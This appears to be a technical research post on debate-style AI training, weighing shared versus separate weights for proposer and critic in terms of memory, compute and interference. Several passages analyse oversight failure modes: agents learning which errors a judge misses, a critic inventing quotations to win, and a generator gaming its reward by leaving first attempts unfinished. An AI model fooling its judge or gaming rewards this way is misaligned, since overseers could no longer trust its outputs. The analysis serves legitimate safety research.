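The drawback is that neither agent is rewarded for correcting the judge. If the judge missed a danger in a reply, a critic in a debate could win the verdict by explaining it. Here, the judge never reads the feedback, and the feedback agent gets no reward for pointing out the danger because its label would disagree with the judge's. In the first stage of training, it would even lose reward for disagreeing. And if its advice merely disguised a danger that the judge had caught, both agents would get the same reward as if the advice had removed it.

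This is close to the arrangement that Irving and colleagues rejected in 2018, with "seems safe to the judge" in place of "seems honest". It can work well when the judge's labels are reliable, as they may be for many harmful requests. For a long proof or a research plan that the judge can't assess unaided, the two agents could together learn which errors the judge misses.

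## What does sharing weights save, and what does it cost?

Sharing weights saves memory because the developer trains one model instead of two. It saves little else, since both designs must produce critiques and verdicts. The possible drawback is harder to measure. Training the model in one role may help or hurt its performance in the other, and either effect remains in the model after training.

### Memory

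A model takes up far more memory during training than when it only produces text. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing this memory, counts 16 bytes per parameter. It assumes the common optimiser Adam and mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps 32-bit copies for the updates. The 16 bytes consist of:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
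- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam uses to set the size of each step.

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count of 16 bytes per parameter. Training a policy with 30 billion parameters therefore requires $30\times10^9\times16$ bytes, or 480 GB, which fills six 80 GB GPUs. A frozen critic of the same size adds only 60 GB, because it needs just its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. A second trained model of that size adds another 480 GB, and Kenton and colleagues give this doubling as the drawback of separate weights.

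Adapters change these numbers. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the large model fixed and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix it adapts. In *MADA-RL*, each adapter has 18.5 million parameters, about 1% of the 1.78 billion in the underlying model. An adapter 1% the size of a 30-billion-parameter model would need 4.8 GB.

| What the developer trains | Memory |
|---|---|
| One full model for both roles | 480 GB |
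| A full policy, with a frozen critic of the same size | 540 GB |
| A full policy, with an adapter on a frozen copy of the starting model as critic | 545 GB |
| Two full models | 960 GB |
| One adapter for both roles, on a frozen model | 65 GB |
| One adapter for each role, on the same frozen model | 70 GB |

A critic that is an adapter on a frozen copy of the model needs only about 5 GB more memory to keep learning than a frozen critic does. If both roles are adapters, sharing weights saves about 5 GB out of 70, so memory is a weak reason to share them.

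However, an adapter may not learn as much as a full model. *MADA-RL* tests two strong mathematics models that other groups had trained in full, and repeats their training with adapters on the same data. Average accuracy was lower with adapters, at 40.5% compared with 44.3% for one model and 41.3% compared with 43.1% for the other.

The table covers only weights, gradients and optimiser state, and assumes that the GPUs split these without duplication. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) lists what else takes up memory, mainly activations, temporary buffers and fragmentation. Many reinforcement learning systems also keep another copy of the weights for generating text quickly, which would add 60 GB for each full model. Both designs also need memory for the judge.

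Two separate models don't always need the full 960 GB of GPU memory. If they train in long turns, the model not being trained needs only its weights, so the GPUs hold about 540 GB at a time and the rest can stay in cheaper storage. Using a smaller critic also reduces memory use, since one with 8 billion parameters adds 128 GB if the developer trains all of it.

### Critiques and verdicts

Debate also requires more text for each answer that the policy learns from. As an example, take the sampling method of Kenton and colleagues, with eight votes from the judge on every debate, and suppose that the algorithm draws eight versions of whichever turn it is training. This is what it takes to train the policy on 16 answers:

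| Method | Problems | Answers written | Critiques written | Judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 2 | 16 | 0 | 128 |
| Debate, frozen critic | 2 | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| Debate, critic also learns | 4 | 18 | 32 | 256 |

In the last row, two problems train the proposer and the other two train the critic. Each problem that trains the critic needs one answer, eight critiques of it, and eight verdicts on each critique. These counts are the same whether the critic shares the policy's weights or has its own. Freezing the critic halves the number of verdicts per trained answer, but the developer may already have spent compute training that critic. One frozen critic can serve several policies, which spreads that compute across them.

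Judging can take a large share of the computation. Early verdicts in the RLAIF runs were about 3,000 words long, so eight of them totaled 24,000 words per answer, although a smaller model wrote them. Critiques take more computation than their word limit suggests, because the limit doesn't cover the critic's private reasoning. A small separate critic reduces the computation for each critique, since computation per word is roughly proportional to model size.

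Kenton and colleagues also found that debate took more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak, which they expected because debate used a lower learning rate and gave half of each batch to the critic. Separate weights would not remove either cause, since the critic would still need its own examples and two models that adapt to each other may still need small steps to remain stable. But a developer could then lower the learning rate for only the critic or only the proposer. With shared weights, the nearest equivalent is to make one role's examples count more in the update.

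If the developer deploys only the proposer's first response, the judge, the critiques and any second model are needed only during training. The changes that training made to the policy's weights remain, and under the shared design these include everything the critic learned. If the critic learned to win debates by inventing quotations, that training would have changed the same weights that users later rely on. The different prompt may keep the habit confined to the critic's role, but the published debate runs don't test this. If the critic is a separate model, the developer can discard its weights after training.

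### Does practice as a critic help the policy?

Kenton and colleagues warn that two roles with the same weights may interfere with each other's learning, but they did not measure this. Sharing weights could also help, because a model that learns to spot a bad argument may become less likely to write one.

In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found clear signs of this kind of transfer. They trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on about 40,000 examples, each with an image, a question and two answers. The model had to reason about which answer was better, or declare a tie. Most of its reward came from matching a label from a person or a GPT model, and a tenth came from using the required format.

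The model's average score over 24 tests rose from 54.28 to 57.38, although its training had only asked it to judge. The average includes two tests of judging, so the gain in answering is slightly smaller. The researchers also trained the model for the format alone, to check whether it had merely learned to think before answering. In the table, the answering column averages the 22 tests that don't involve judging, and every model used a prompt that told it to think first:

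| Training | Answering tests | Judging tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| Format only | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| Judging examples | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Answering examples | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Both kinds, mixed together | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then answering | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Answering, then judging | 57.5 | 64.9 |

Training the model to judge improved its answers almost as much as training it to answer did, and the format explains little of this gain. But training it to answer lowered its judging score from 62.0 to 57.2, so a policy trained only to answer may become a worse critic even as it improves at the task. This is evidence against the idea that sharing weights automatically keeps the critic as skilled as the policy, and the critic probably needs its own training.

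Of these schedules, mixing answering and judging examples is the closest to self-play, where each batch trains both roles. Mixed training produced worse answers than training on either kind alone, and worse judgments than training on judging examples alone, which looks like interference between the two skills. Training on answering first and judging afterwards gave the best answers of all, so the same weights can hold both skills, and the interference may come from learning them at the same time. But the differences are only a point or two, and Wang and colleagues report a single score for each schedule.

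The judging practice also helped the model choose among its own answers. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, the trained model got 30.6% right with one attempt and 44.1% when it wrote 128 answers and compared them in pairs to pick a winner. Accuracy was 34.7% when the original model picked the winner and 32.9% with a majority vote. At least one of the 128 answers was right on 97.7% of the problems, so even the trained model missed most of the available gain when choosing.

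This transfer may be weaker in debate. The judging examples had labels, and many of them rewarded the model for noticing that an answer described something absent from the image. The researchers think part of the improvement came from the model looking at images more carefully. A debate critic earns reward for changing a judge's verdict, without a label to check its criticism against. It can therefore be rewarded for quibbling, which may not help the policy the way practice at finding real errors should.

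### One policy or one for each role

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared shared and separate policies directly. They trained teams of language-model roles that work together on mathematics or programming problems. There were three kinds of team:

- **Evaluator loop:** a generator answers, and an evaluator gives a verdict and a critique. Unless the verdict is "correct", the generator tries again, with up to three attempts in mathematics and two in programming.
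- **Voting:** three generators answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Planner and workers:** one role writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and another role writes the final answer.

The models were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Each team was trained once with one adapter shared by all its roles and once with a separate adapter for each type of role, for 36 training runs in total. Every role received the same reward, based only on whether the team's final answer was correct. The table gives each team's best accuracy with separate adapters, followed by its best with a shared adapter. The second column is a single model trained to answer alone.

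| Task and model size | Trained alone | Evaluator loop | Voting | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 31.4% | 39.5 / 29.5% | 28.5 / 28.3% | 36.0 / 31.6% |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 49.9% | 57.6 / 50.5% | 50.9 / 46.5% | 55.5 / 52.3% |
| Mathematics, 4B | 66.6% | 75.2 / 65.8% | 68.1 / 59.4% | 67.9 / 69.6% |
| Programming, 0.6B | 11.8% | 15.3 / 13.2% | 13.1 / 11.7% | 15.9 / 14.6% |
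| Programming, 1.7B | 19.4% | 22.7 / 16.2% | 18.9 / 16.7% | 21.8 / 19.0% |
| Programming, 4B | 33.3% | 30.3 / 38.1% | 32.2 / 29.7% | 33.6 / 31.3% |

Training improved every team. Separate adapters had the higher peak in 16 of the 18 pairs. Zeng and colleagues treat gaps below about two points as ties, and by that standard separate adapters clearly won 13 pairs and clearly lost one. The loss was on programming with the largest evaluator loop, and it may not mean much because the run with separate adapters stopped earlier. When the programming runs were compared at the same step, separate adapters were clearly ahead only for the two smaller evaluator loops.

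In mathematics, the advantage of separate adapters often didn't last. This table shows their lead in percentage points when each run was at its peak, and then at the last step that both runs reached:

| Model size | Evaluator loop | Voting | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | +10.1, then +8.6 | +0.3, then −2.3 | +4.5, then +1.1 |
| 1.7B | +7.1, then +2.0 | +4.4, then −5.8 | +3.1, then −1.6 |
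| 4B | +9.4, then +7.8 | +8.8, then −1.9 | −1.7, then −9.1 |

A developer with reference answers could stop each run at its peak and would usually prefer separate adapters. Without reference answers, the developer might train past the peak, and the shared adapter would then look better for two of the three kinds of team.

### Why sharing was slower and separation less stable

The shared adapters learned slowly partly because of how the algorithm weighted the roles. It averaged the loss over the tokens (roughly, words) in each output, then over outputs. A 50-token verdict therefore counted as much as a 5,000-token solution, so each token in the verdict had 100 times the weight. In mathematics, the roles that settled the team's answer wrote much shorter outputs than the roles that solved problems, and they supplied a disproportionately large share of the gradient. In programming, where output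 lengths were more similar, the roles' shares of the gradient were also more similar.

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on the voting team with 1.7 billion parameters by weighting each role according to its average output length. The shared adapter then reached 90% of the gain used for comparison at step 136 instead of step 281. Separate adapters took 109 steps on a similar measure. So at least some of the apparent interference between roles comes from how the roles are weighted, which a developer can change. The reweighted run also peaked at about the same accuracy as separate adapters and then declined, as they had.

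With separate adapters, the same team declined from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. The adapter shared by its three generators received three times as many examples as the aggregator's, and the software turned these into three updates per training step instead of one. When the three updates were combined into one, the team learned just as fast and did not decline during a longer run, which it finished with a higher score than the single model trained alone.

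Too many updates can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator loop, which has only one generator, also declined late in training. Still, both problems show how easily differences in training settings can be mistaken for an effect of sharing weights. Each run also used only one random seed, and separate adapters gave the team more trainable parameters in total.

### How much of this applies to debate?

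The evaluator loop most resembles debate, and it gained the most from separate adapters. But its evaluator mainly learned to notice when the length limit had cut off an answer. A fixed rule that sent back every unfinished answer worked about as well at the two larger sizes. The evaluator helped by giving the generator another turn, rather than by finding a hidden error and explaining it to a judge.

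The generator adapted to this help by leaving more first attempts unfinished. Near the peak for the largest model in mathematics, the results were:

| Training | First attempt correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 40% | 75% |
| Shared adapter | 61% | 68% |
| Single model trained alone | 64% | 64% |

The design with the best final answers had by far the worst first attempts, so a developer who plans to discard the critic and deploy only the first answer would rank the designs in reverse. Debate training avoids this problem because the proposer gets only one attempt, and the judge rules on it. Much of the loop's advantage came from having more room to write. When Zeng and colleagues tripled the length limit for a single model trained alone, it reached 76.3%, slightly above the loop's 75.2%.

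The roles in these teams also share one goal, whereas the two sides in a debate compete, so changes to shared weights may conflict more often in debate. But training all the weights of a large model leaves more capacity to keep two roles separate than training a small adapter does. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about which design would work better for debate at the scale of Kenton and colleagues' runs.

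Giving each role half of a batch doesn't guarantee that each supplies half of the gradient. If a debate algorithm averages over tokens, short critiques could dominate the update and slow the proposer's learning. The critic's private reasoning may even out the lengths, since the algorithm trains on that text too. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and don't report how the gradient divided between the roles, so an imbalance remains a possible reason for their slower training. A developer can check for one by measuring each role's gradient separately.

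### Small adapters as critics

*MADA-RL* shows that a developer can train separate roles with little extra memory, although its roles also cooperate and no judge chooses between them. Three generators answer a mathematics problem, then three critics read those answers and each write a new one. The team's score is the average accuracy of the critics. All six have their own adapters on one frozen model, with 110 million trainable parameters in total. At 16 bytes per trainable parameter, the adapters need about 1.8 GB, compared with 28.5 GB for training the whole model.

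The generators train first. The critics then learn from an advantage, the number that determines how strongly an update favours or discourages an answer:

$$A=2\,(\text{correct}-\text{acc}_G)+R_{\text{len}}.$$

Here "correct" is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\text{acc}_G$ is the share of generators that were right, and $R_{\text{len}}$ is a small reward for brevity. Without the brevity reward, a critic gets $+2$ if it is right when every generator was wrong. When every generator was right, the critic gets 0 if it is right and $-2$ if it is wrong.

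This is meant to teach critics to correct the generators instead of copying them. But $\text{acc}_G$ is already fixed when the critic writes, so subtracting it should change only the noise in training, apart from details such as clipping and rescaling. The same is true of the improvement reward in *Critique-RL*. Consistent with this, the team reached 41.1% accuracy with critics trained on the ordinary advantage and 41.9% with critics trained on the new one, a gap that could easily be chance.

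The full method scored 41.9%, a gain of 2.0 percentage points over the 39.9% scored by the untrained model playing all six roles. The generators alone improved by only 0.6 points, from 36.1% to 36.7%, so most of the benefit appeared after the critics had revised the answers. The experiment included no version in which generators and critics share one adapter, so it can't show whether separating the roles helped.

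These critics also require computation after training. All six roles have to run on every question, and together they generate about 33,800 tokens each time. The researchers haven't compared this with using the same computation for more attempts by one strong model. If a developer kept only the generators, as in debate training, the gain would be just 0.6 points.
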